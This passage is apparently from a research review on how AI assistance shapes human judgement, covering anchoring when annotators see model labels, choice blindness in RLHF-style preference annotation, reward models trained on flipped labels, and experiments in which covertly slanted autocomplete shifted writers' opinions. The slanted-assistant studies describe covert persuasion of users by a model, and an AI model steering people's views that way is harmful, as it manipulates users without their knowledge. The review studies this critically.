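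Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, covering 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Reading an hour-long interview with the topics already marked may save more effort than checking a short excerpt against a list of labels.

The model also affected which topics the experts thought of. In an earlier stage, two of them listed topics unaided and the other two started from a list generated by GPT-4. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12, most of which came from the model's list. Each expert had an assigned interview to read, so the interviews may explain some of the difference. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it covered only about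 6% of the material. Someone reviewing a model's labels may not notice that a category is missing, even if they can reject a bad label.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted this design to test whether a warning reduces anchoring. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from annual school improvement plans by Missouri principals. Each analyst worked on some plans unaided, some with a model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring. Agreement with the model averaged 55% unaided, 73% with suggestions, and 71% with suggestions and the warning.

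With the warning, the 19-point gap shrank by about 2 points. With six analysts, that could easily be chance. The order of the conditions also complicates the comparison, because every analyst worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and finally with the warning. Practice may have contributed to the rise in agreement, and the analysts had already got used to accepting suggestions before they saw the warning.

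Akter and colleagues found no significant differences between the three conditions and the model working alone in how often each of the 13 topics was used. This result can be consistent with the anchoring they also report, because an analyst who moves a topic from one paragraph to another can come closer to the model's labels without using that topic more often. The comparison was also imprecise. For the most common topic, even a 15-point change in frequency might not have reached statistical significance. The overall frequencies may have been stable, as the researchers conclude, but the data are also compatible with shifts large enough to matter.

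### Annotators compared with themselves

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments from 2026. The same people labelled social media comments about the housing market in two rounds, working unaided in the first and correcting a language model's labels in the second. The labels covered how concerned a commenter was, what made housing more or less affordable, and what the commenter blamed or credited.

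In the second round, the annotators agreed with one another much more, and both the distribution of labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly. The model's own labels didn't shift similarly between the rounds, so differences in the comments probably don't explain the change. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation reduces the annotators' subjectivity. The same people did both rounds, so the change can't be due to one group having different views from another. Practice could still explain the greater agreement, because everyone did the unaided round first, and people who have labelled a few hundred comments together may agree more anyway.

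Higher agreement is also ambiguous, because when annotators have all seen the same suggestions, part of their agreement comes from the suggestions. Two annotators who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin agree half the time. If each independently copies a model's answer half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, they agree 62.5% of the time, even though neither has read the item being labeled. This matters because dataset builders usually take agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

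Other experiments found less convergence on the model. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark where events in a video began and ended and whether they were normal or abnormal. The suggestions came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and the researchers balanced the order of assisted and unaided sessions. With suggestions, annotators were 23% faster on average and more consistent with one another, but their labels matched a human consensus about as well as they did without suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped people place event boundaries in the same spots. If so, the suggestions removed some noise without much changing what people thought they had seen.

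Suggestions can also make labels more varied. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) found more diverse labels with a model's help than without it. The study used FrameNet, a large catalogue of the situations that words bring to mind. Nobody can remember the whole catalogue, so a suggestion may remind annotators of options they would not have considered. This benefit is probably smaller with a codebook of 20 labels on one screen.

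### Why annotators accept suggestions

An annotator might accept a model's suggestion because it acts as an anchor, because accepting it is less work than thinking the question through, because they consider the model a better judge, or because it points to something in the text they had missed. Several of these reasons may apply at once, and most experiments so far cannot separate them, because showing annotators a model's real suggestions makes all of them possible.

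The strongest evidence about effort comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. A random half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

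People who faced this extra step rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). So effort influences how often people accept suggestions, though its effect in this experiment was small. It probably cannot explain much of what Schroeder and colleagues found, because their annotators worked no faster with suggestions than without them.

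The evidence is mixed on whether annotators follow suggestions because they trust the source. About 1,200 participants in the emissions study had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This suggests that trust in the source matters, although people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect accuracy. The experiment with New York excerpts varied the stated source, and the words "from AI" made little difference. However, "Suggested tags:" already implies that someone competent chose the tags. A stricter test would attribute identical suggestions to a model, a beginner and a random number generator.

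Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of first impressions. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how people handled the next seven. If people were deferring to this particular AI because it seemed competent, three errors in a row should have made them more suspicious, at least if they noticed the errors. Either they judged each table afresh or they relied on attitudes that three examples could not change.

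People were much better at catching some kinds of error than others. They rejected 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those that gave a value from the wrong year or category, which they could check against the table. They rejected only 31% of suggestions that broke the task's rules about which values count. On one table, the suggestion was correct but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. This last result suggests that people don't simply approve whatever is on the screen. They seem to compare the suggestion with their own reading and make mistakes when that reading is poor. Annotators may depend more on suggestions in interpretive tasks, where they have less to check them against, but these data cannot show that.

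A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy either. The bonus was only 75 pence, and participants may already have been doing their best. So payment can fail to reduce errors even when every question has a right answer.

Anchoring in the strict sense remains untested here. To isolate it, researchers would have to show annotators labels they know are arbitrary, just as the subjects who watched a wheel of fortune knew their number was arbitrary. If annotators still moved toward those labels, neither deference nor useful information could explain it. The studies of policy interviews and school plans both describe their results as anchoring bias, but they measured movement toward the model's suggestions, which all four explanations predict.

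In the New York data, different groups saw suggestions from different models, and for the label "Employers", people's choices depended on which model they saw. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions matched GPT-4 with a score of 0.91, and the crowd that saw Llama's matched Llama with 0.96. If the two crowds had chosen the same excerpts, GPT-4 and Llama would have had to match each other with a score of at least about 0.86, but they matched with only 0.50. The two crowds must therefore have applied the label to different excerpts, rather than converging on the same, better labels as they might have if any assistance simply made people more careful.

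### When moving toward the model is an improvement

Assisted labels are not necessarily worse. If a model is usually right, annotators should take its suggestions seriously, and the resulting shift makes their labels more accurate. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they write, a language model caught a clue that unaided annotators had overlooked. The clue was an Italian comment that translates as "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the writer was vegetarian. Someone who must check 20 labels against every excerpt will probably overlook some too.

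The low scores of 0.47 and 0.44 against the unaided New York crowd are also hard to interpret, because annotators agreed with one another only weakly to moderately on this task. Even an excellent labeller would match their majority imperfectly. A second unaided crowd in each city would have shown how well two groups of people match without a model, but the experiment had only one. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better, at 0.62, than either matched the crowd. The models may have read the excerpts more carefully than the people did, or they may share habits of interpretation from similar training data, such as applying "Employers" whenever someone mentions a job.

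Researchers can settle this for emissions figures by consulting the correct values. For the New York excerpts, they would need some other standard. One candidate is the intent of the community workers who wrote the codebook, since they knew what they wanted to learn from the conversations. They had labelled excerpts themselves, so researchers could check whether suggestions bring crowdworkers closer to those labels or further from them. This would test whether the suggestions serve the codebook's purpose, except in cases where the community workers disagree or had never considered the question.

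Researchers could also run a test that doesn't require correct labels, by replacing some of the model's suggestions with labels the model had rejected. If annotators accepted the substitutes about as often as the originals, their acceptance would not depend on the quality of the suggestions. It would be more likely that the original suggestions were useful information if annotators refused most of the substitutes. Beck and colleagues did something close to this for a task with right answers, but none of the studies on interpretive labels did.

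Some researchers would reject the search for a single standard. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that treating disagreement among annotators as technical noise is a fallacy, because the disagreement can carry information about the people and the question. If five people read a speaker's remark about vaccines differently, the spread of their answers may be the most accurate record available. A suggestion that brings all five to the same defensible label would then lose information, even though no individual answer got worse. This objection is strongest for questions such as how worried a commenter sounds, and weak for questions about the contents of a table in a company report.

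Showing annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own avoids some of the difficulty. *WhoSaidIt* used this procedure, and an expert later reviewed the cases in which annotators and model disagreed. Because every item has a label recorded before the annotator saw the model's, researchers can see how many labels changed and in which direction. The procedure takes more work, since annotators have to do the full task before they get any help. They may also feel some pressure to defend an answer they have already given, which would make the suggestions seem less influential than they would be if annotators saw them before answering.

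### Suggestions about which reply is better

All of these experiments concern categories, topics, boundaries or figures. RLHF relies mostly on comparisons between two replies, and there seems to be no published experiment that showed annotators a model's verdict on such a pair and compared their choices with those of people who saw none. This gap is serious because model assistance is already used in this kind of work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, gave its human annotators a guideline that included instructions on using language models. The evidence is that it removed those instructions when it gave the same guideline to models.

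Any such experiment would need to allow for a lot of inconsistency in people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing any suggestion. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random variation alone would produce that figure if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time.

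If a suggestion raises an annotator's chance of applying a label from 40% to 60%, it shifts their preference by about 0.8 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A shift of that size against a reply the annotator would normally choose 80% of the time would lower the chance of choosing it to 64%. If the annotator had no preference, the chance would fall from 50% to 31%.

The effect on annotators who compare two replies could be smaller than this. They can't overlook a reply the way people overlook a label on a long list, so a suggestion has less to add. The effect could also be larger, because the codebook told annotators what "Employers" meant, whereas an annotator who has to pick the better reply may have no definition of "better" to check the model's verdict against. To find out, researchers could show one group a verdict favoring reply A, another a verdict favoring reply B and a third no verdict,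 then ask everyone again a few weeks later with the verdicts removed.

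## Do annotators notice when their choice has been swapped?

The annotators in the labelling experiments saw a model's suggestion before they answered. Psychologists have also studied how people respond when they are misinformed about their own answer after giving it. Many accept the false answer as their own and defend it, which is called choice blindness. Wu tested for choice blindness in a task modelled on RLHF annotation and interprets the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences during the task.

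### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

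People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting everything they reported afterwards. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Raters found the reasons people gave for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some reasons fit only the face the person was now holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, while others fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

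### What happens after a false choice

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) later repeated the trick with 40 people and then had them choose between the same faces again. People picked the face they had originally chosen in 93% of ordinary pairs but only 57% of swapped pairs, and in 44% of pairs where they had missed the swap. The 44% figure may exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences could be both more likely to miss a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. Comparing 93% with 57% avoids this problem because the 57% figure includes every swap.

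Familiarity with the rejected face doesn't explain the change. In a second experiment, some people spent ten seconds looking at a photograph they knew they had rejected, and 78% of their later choices still matched their original ones, compared with 62% after a swap.

The effect on faces may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. About six minutes after the choices, swaps had weakened people's preference for the face they had originally chosen. Two weeks later, the 25 people who returned favoured their original choices equally in swapped and ordinary pairs. We would expect this pattern if people had a preference all along and the swap temporarily biased their answers.

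Results for political opinions are mixed. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The researchers asked voters about 12 issues and secretly changed many of their answers to favour the other side. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Their voting intentions then moved 16 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the altered answers favoured, compared with 2 points among voters whose answers the researchers had not changed.

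*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted this study for Argentina's 2015 election. In the face-to-face version, people missed 60% of the altered answers, yet nobody who had favoured a candidate changed their voting intention. About 3,100 people completed an online version, in which 5% of those with altered answers changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. People can evidently miss an altered answer about taxes or schools while holding a firm preference between two candidates.

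Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed 140 people for a week. The participants accepted about half of the altered answers. Relative to the unaltered questions, their views on the altered ones had moved about 13 points toward the false answer a few minutes later and about 5 points a week later. They were most likely to correct an alteration when their original view was extreme and they were confident in it.

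### Swapped replies in an annotation task

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each of them judged 20 pairs of short AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They read the preceding conversation, saw both replies side by side and selected the better one. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a new page with a single reply, not labeled A or B, under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, the reply was the one they had rejected.

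Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, but this assumes the 200 trials were independent. All 18 detections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the interval is too narrow.

Participants may also have noticed some of the swaps counted as undetected. The language models that coded the justifications counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected. Criticising the reply was not enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

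The coders also checked which reply each justification was about.

| What the justification described | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed reply, which the participant had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| The reply the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |

The first group is the best evidence that people built their reasons from the text in front of them. In one conversation, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that linked the name to Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised this as specific and accurate. Still, people can see merits in a reply they ranked second, so a justification that mentions those merits doesn't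 show that the participant would now choose that reply.

In the second group, people wrote about something they remembered from their original choice, even though a different reply was on the screen. Wu calls this implicit detection, though they may also have barely read the page. Either way, the memory makes it less likely that they originally picked without reading. It doesn't prove that they had a preference, because someone who read both replies and then tossed a coin might remember the result too.

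Generic comments such as "Good response. I like it" are the hardest to interpret, because they could come from a person with no opinion or from one with a clear opinion who wants to finish quickly. It would help to know how often people wrote such comments when their choice had not been swapped, but Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped trials.

### Does a missed swap mean there was no preference?

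To report a swap, an annotator has to remember the chosen reply, read the new page closely enough to see the difference, trust their memory over the page, and then say something. If each step happens 55% of the time, independently of the others, people will report only

0.55⁴ ≈ 9%

of swaps, even if every one of them had a clear preference.

The justification page appeared less than a second after participants made their choice, so they had little time to forget. But they were reading 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts and had no reason to memorise them. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swapped faces if they had been asked to look for swaps.

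Whether annotators notice a swap probably also depends on how much they trust the page. When the Swedish voters corrected an altered answer, they said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one suspected the researchers. An annotator who sees the wrong reply may likewise assume they clicked the wrong button.

Reluctance to complain can't fully explain why people accept swaps. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave people a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", and they still accepted 77% of ordinary swaps. On other trials, the program dragged the cursor to the wrong face but then displayed the face the person had wanted, and people rejected it 59% of the time. They seem to have inferred what they had chosen partly from where the cursor went.

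Researchers disagree about whether people who don't report a swap have failed to notice it. Johansson and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which pupils widened when people reported a swap but not when they missed one. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, also measured pupils and report evidence that some people detect swaps without saying so. Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference to developers, because an annotator who notices a swap but stays silent produces the same data as one who doesn't notice. It does matter when judging whether the annotator had a preference, because someone who silently notices a swap knows which reply they chose.

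The face experiments are more direct evidence that people who miss a swap can still have a preference. People who chose the same face 93% of the time in ordinary pairs still missed most swaps. Johansson and colleagues make the same point, and add that if we dismissed such choices as meaningless, we would have to dismiss a great many measurements of preference too. The 93% is probably somewhat inflated, though. In the Singapore study, explaining an unswapped choice strengthened the preference for it. The figure was also lower, at 83%, in the second face experiment, where people explained their choices but didn't rate the faces.

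Wu's participants may have had weaker preferences than people looking at faces. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. But people with firm preferences that differed from those labels would also disagree with the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range of labels from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, and annotators could miss a swap anywhere in that range.

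Asking participants to compare the same pairs again would be more informative. If they picked the same reply about half the time, whether or not their choice had been swapped, they probably had no preference. If they were consistent on ordinary pairs but not on swapped ones, they had a preference that a false record could change. If they were consistent on both, they simply failed to notice or report the swaps. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, and lists retesting as future work in the paper's limitations section. Wu writes that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments on faces and politics.

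According to the limitations section, professional annotation tools also often keep both replies on the screen, and standard annotation doesn't require written reasons. Having to write a justification might make people read more carefully, or it might lead them to produce reasons for whichever reply they are shown. The 91% may therefore not apply to professional annotators.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

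Participants chose before the page displayed the wrong reply, so missing a swap didn't make the original label wrong, and the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels in a dataset are bad. To study the effect of bad labels, Wu reversed some of the 160,800 labels in the HH-RLHF training data and trained reward models on the result. One model, DeBERTa, had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other, Gemma, had 2 billion.

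Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies in held-out data. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the gap for DeBERTa, while Gemma's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

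The Bradley–Terry formula explains why these measures come apart. Suppose annotators prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, which gives A a lead of 2.2 points. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, the share that favours A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and A's lead falls to 1.05, less than half. But A still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer who checks only accuracy would see no problem.

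A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since developers could widen it by multiplying all the scores by two, so Wu also tested the models' choices. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had another model write 64 replies, took the one each reward model scored highest, and scored these picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased, and at 50%, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose as the number of replies increased, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought that selection was working.

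The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu separately tested reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps and the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the clear cases left it largely intact. In DeBERTa, reversing the close calls changed which reply scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear cases.

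Wu suggests that reward models learn most from close comparisons. This can't be the whole explanation, because under the training formula a reversed label shifts the scores more when the original preference was clear. But if the finding holds for other models and datasets, errors would do the most damage on the pairs where annotators are least sure.

Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely with these pairs, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. When the models were calmly told that they had picked the other reply, they were more likely to go along with it if their first choice had gone against the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference. Evidence from people is less consistent. Strandberg and colleagues found that people with strong, confident views were somewhat less susceptible, but in the original face experiment, participants were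 no more likely to miss a swap when the faces were similar.

The thresholds of 16% and 33% may not apply to the reward models that companies use, which typically have at least 7 billion parameters and might tolerate more errors. They also exclude any errors already in HH-RLHF, because they count only the labels that Wu reversed. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10–15% of the labels were already noise. The true figure could be higher. If researchers and annotators independently chose the response that both groups generally liked less, and did so at the same rate, 63% agreement would put that rate at about 25%.

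## Does writing with an opinionated model change what people think?

Email programs and word processors now commonly offer to finish the user's sentence. Unlike annotators, who judge texts that someone else wrote, people who write about a public issue are stating their own opinions. Suggestions that favour one side might change what they write, and perhaps also what they think afterwards.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first experiment to measure both effects on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply in at least five sentences to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant began typing a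 suggestion in grey, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group, and that it is bad when assisting the other. A single instruction at the start was not enough, because the model's suggestions tended to match the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers also inserted a reminder before the writer's latest sentence. Human raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its endings to sentences the writer had begun.

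### Essays moved further than opinions

A separate panel of 500 people labelled the sentences in the essays. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. According to Jakesch and colleagues, writers with the positive assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they should describe odds. That would mean about 44% of sentences were positive in the first group and about 55% were negative in the second. A doubling of the shares themselves would be too large to fit the average scores in the paper.

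The participants then took a survey that asked whether social media is, overall, good for society. Among unaided writers, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. On average, the positive assistant moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. A shift of 0.22 would take an average person to about the 59th percentile of the unaided group.

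The essays moved by about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction, more than twice as far as the survey answers. So people wrote opinions that they adopted only in part, if at all. An essay written with such an assistant is an unreliable record of its writer's opinion, much as a label can be of an annotator's preference.

### How much help people accepted

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and about 25% jointly with the model, and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About one person in four accepted none of the model's suggestions, and one in ten let it write more than three-quarters of the post.

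Haste explains some of the effect on the essays. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), essays by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from unaided essays by 0.38. The difference was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

People who already agreed with the model accepted more of its suggestions, but the evidence for this has a flaw. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. These recollections had shifted toward the model's side by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people who accepted a lot of suggestions and changed their minds may have remembered agreeing with the model all along.

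The flaw is also evidence about how people remember their opinions. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. Either people misremembered what they had thought, or they had no definite opinion to remember and inferred one from their current view. Johansson and colleagues saw something similar when people defended faces they had not chosen. If people's memory of an old opinion shifts along with the opinion, they will find it hard to notice any change.

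Few participants noticed that the model was opinionated. Only 10% of those whose opinion it supported, and 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". About a third of the participants who agreed with the model thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who disagreed with it.

### The 2026 experiments

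A single experiment on one fairly mild issue left many questions open. An overlapping team (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues) followed it up with two experiments on 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering analysis later.

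*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. A later survey included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

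On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than unaided writers. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales, the shift is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about twice that in the social media experiment. The assistant also moved people further than the list did. As before, most people didn't notice the slant. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

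The second experiment had a better baseline because its 1,097 participants had stated their opinions weeks earlier. The researchers did not have to rely on memory, and participants were less likely to be defending something they had just said. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the topic. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who had an assistant moved toward its side, while the opinions of those without one did not change.

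Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the whole unaided group is risky. But this selection probably works against the finding, because people in the social media experiment who disagreed with the model seemed to accept less of its text. Those who refused all help from an assistant that favoured testing were probably less keen on testing to begin with, yet they ended up closer to its position. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the work, told Dolan that mere exposure "may be enough".

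### What happens while people write

If people's views shift even when they accept none of the suggestions, the suggestions must affect them in some way other than by supplying text. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them immediately afterwards while replaying the session. The interviewer paused the replay when a suggestion appeared, or when the writer accepted, changed or rejected one, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

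The assistant offered suggestions when writers paused for a second or two, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. One participant, a trained writer, recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said the assistant needed one second to produce something that would have taken them much longer to think of.

Once a suggestion appeared, people mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which was easier than working out what they thought about social media. They could therefore accept suggestions they wouldn't have come up with themselves. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. After accepting a point, people often reworded it and added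 an example from their own lives, which made it feel like theirs. Bhat and colleagues call this process "reactive writing".

Rejecting a suggestion didn't necessarily undo its influence. Two participants who disliked the positive suggestions wrote rebuttals of them, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about. Most participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One noticed having drifted from an initially neutral stance and was comfortable with it for the same reason. But participants could only accept or reject the ideas the assistant offered, and those ideas favored one side.

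Three of the 19, however, found the assistant intrusive, and the trained writer tried typing fast enough to stop its suggestions from appearing. Two others came to trust it so much that they began accepting suggestions before reading them to the end.

Interviews like these call for some caution because the writers may have been reconstructing their thoughts, as people in the choice blindness experiments did when they gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. Watching a replay can remind writers what was on the screen, but it doesn't show them what they would have written without the model.

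Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them by people who wrote unaided. Because the logs come from the 2023 experiment, they help explain the earlier result but do not replicate it. On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner (roughly 249 seconds, against 269). Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the assistant had responded to the unaided writers' pauses, its suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. The researchers conclude that people spent at least the difference, about 40 seconds, evaluating suggestions.

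The essays' topics followed those of the suggestions. For example, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays. The writers had typed about half of that text themselves. Across all 20 topics the researchers identified, writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. If the chance were otherwise 10%, these odds would put it at about 31% and 16%, respectively.

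Those odds exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it was continuing what people had already written. Someone who mentions loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is more convincing, because people were assigned to one at random, so their own interests can't explain the difference. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation than unaided writers did, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections and staying in touch with friends.

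### Hearing arguments or making them

The simplest explanation of the shift in opinions is that the assistant supplied arguments and some of them were good. In that case, writing with it would change opinions much as reading a newspaper column does. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the shift. They would have expected arguments to work gradually, but the essays leaned toward the model's side from the first sentence. This is fairly weak evidence, because the first suggestion could appear as soon as the writer paused, and one good argument may be enough to change how someone starts.

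The group that read a list provides a stronger test. If the arguments alone changed people's views, the list should have shifted them about as much as the assistant did, and it didn't. But people also saw the list only once, before writing, whereas the assistant kept making suggestions that fitted what they had just typed. A closer comparison would show each reader the exact suggestions that another participant had seen, in the same order and for the same length of time, without asking the reader to write.

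The rival explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe what they have argued. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, often with small samples and suspiciously large effects. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories to repeat a classic version. Students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which most of them strongly opposed. Their attitudes then moved toward the increase by 0.31 standard deviations more than those of students who had written on a neutral subject. The neutral group also became more favourable, by about half as much as the others, so the effect would have looked about twice as large without that comparison.

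Some people persuade themselves of a position even when they know they did not choose it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitors at debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Before anyone had spoken, the debaters were more likely to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that it had the better case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither a tenfold rise in the reward for accuracy nor an hour of listening to the other side clearly reduced them. However, the way the debaters divided money between charities gave only weak evidence that their values had shifted along with their beliefs.

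Several theories could explain why arguing for something makes people believe it, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and adjust the belief (cognitive dissonance). They may infer from what they wrote that they agree with it (self-perception). Or the writing may have brought one side's arguments to mind (biased scanning).

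The essay and debating experiments favour the last of these. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict a larger change in people who felt free to refuse the essay, the first because they can't blame the instructions, and the second because people learn little about themselves from something they had to do. But in the experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, students who were reminded that they could refuse changed no more than students who were simply told to write. This doesn't rule out dissonance, since the second group also felt somewhat free and both groups felt more conflicted than the neutral one. The debating result is harder to reconcile with self-perception theory, because the debaters didn't choose their sides and so had little reason to infer their beliefs from them. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debaters had collected more arguments for their own side,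 and apparently failed to allow for this when judging the case as a whole.

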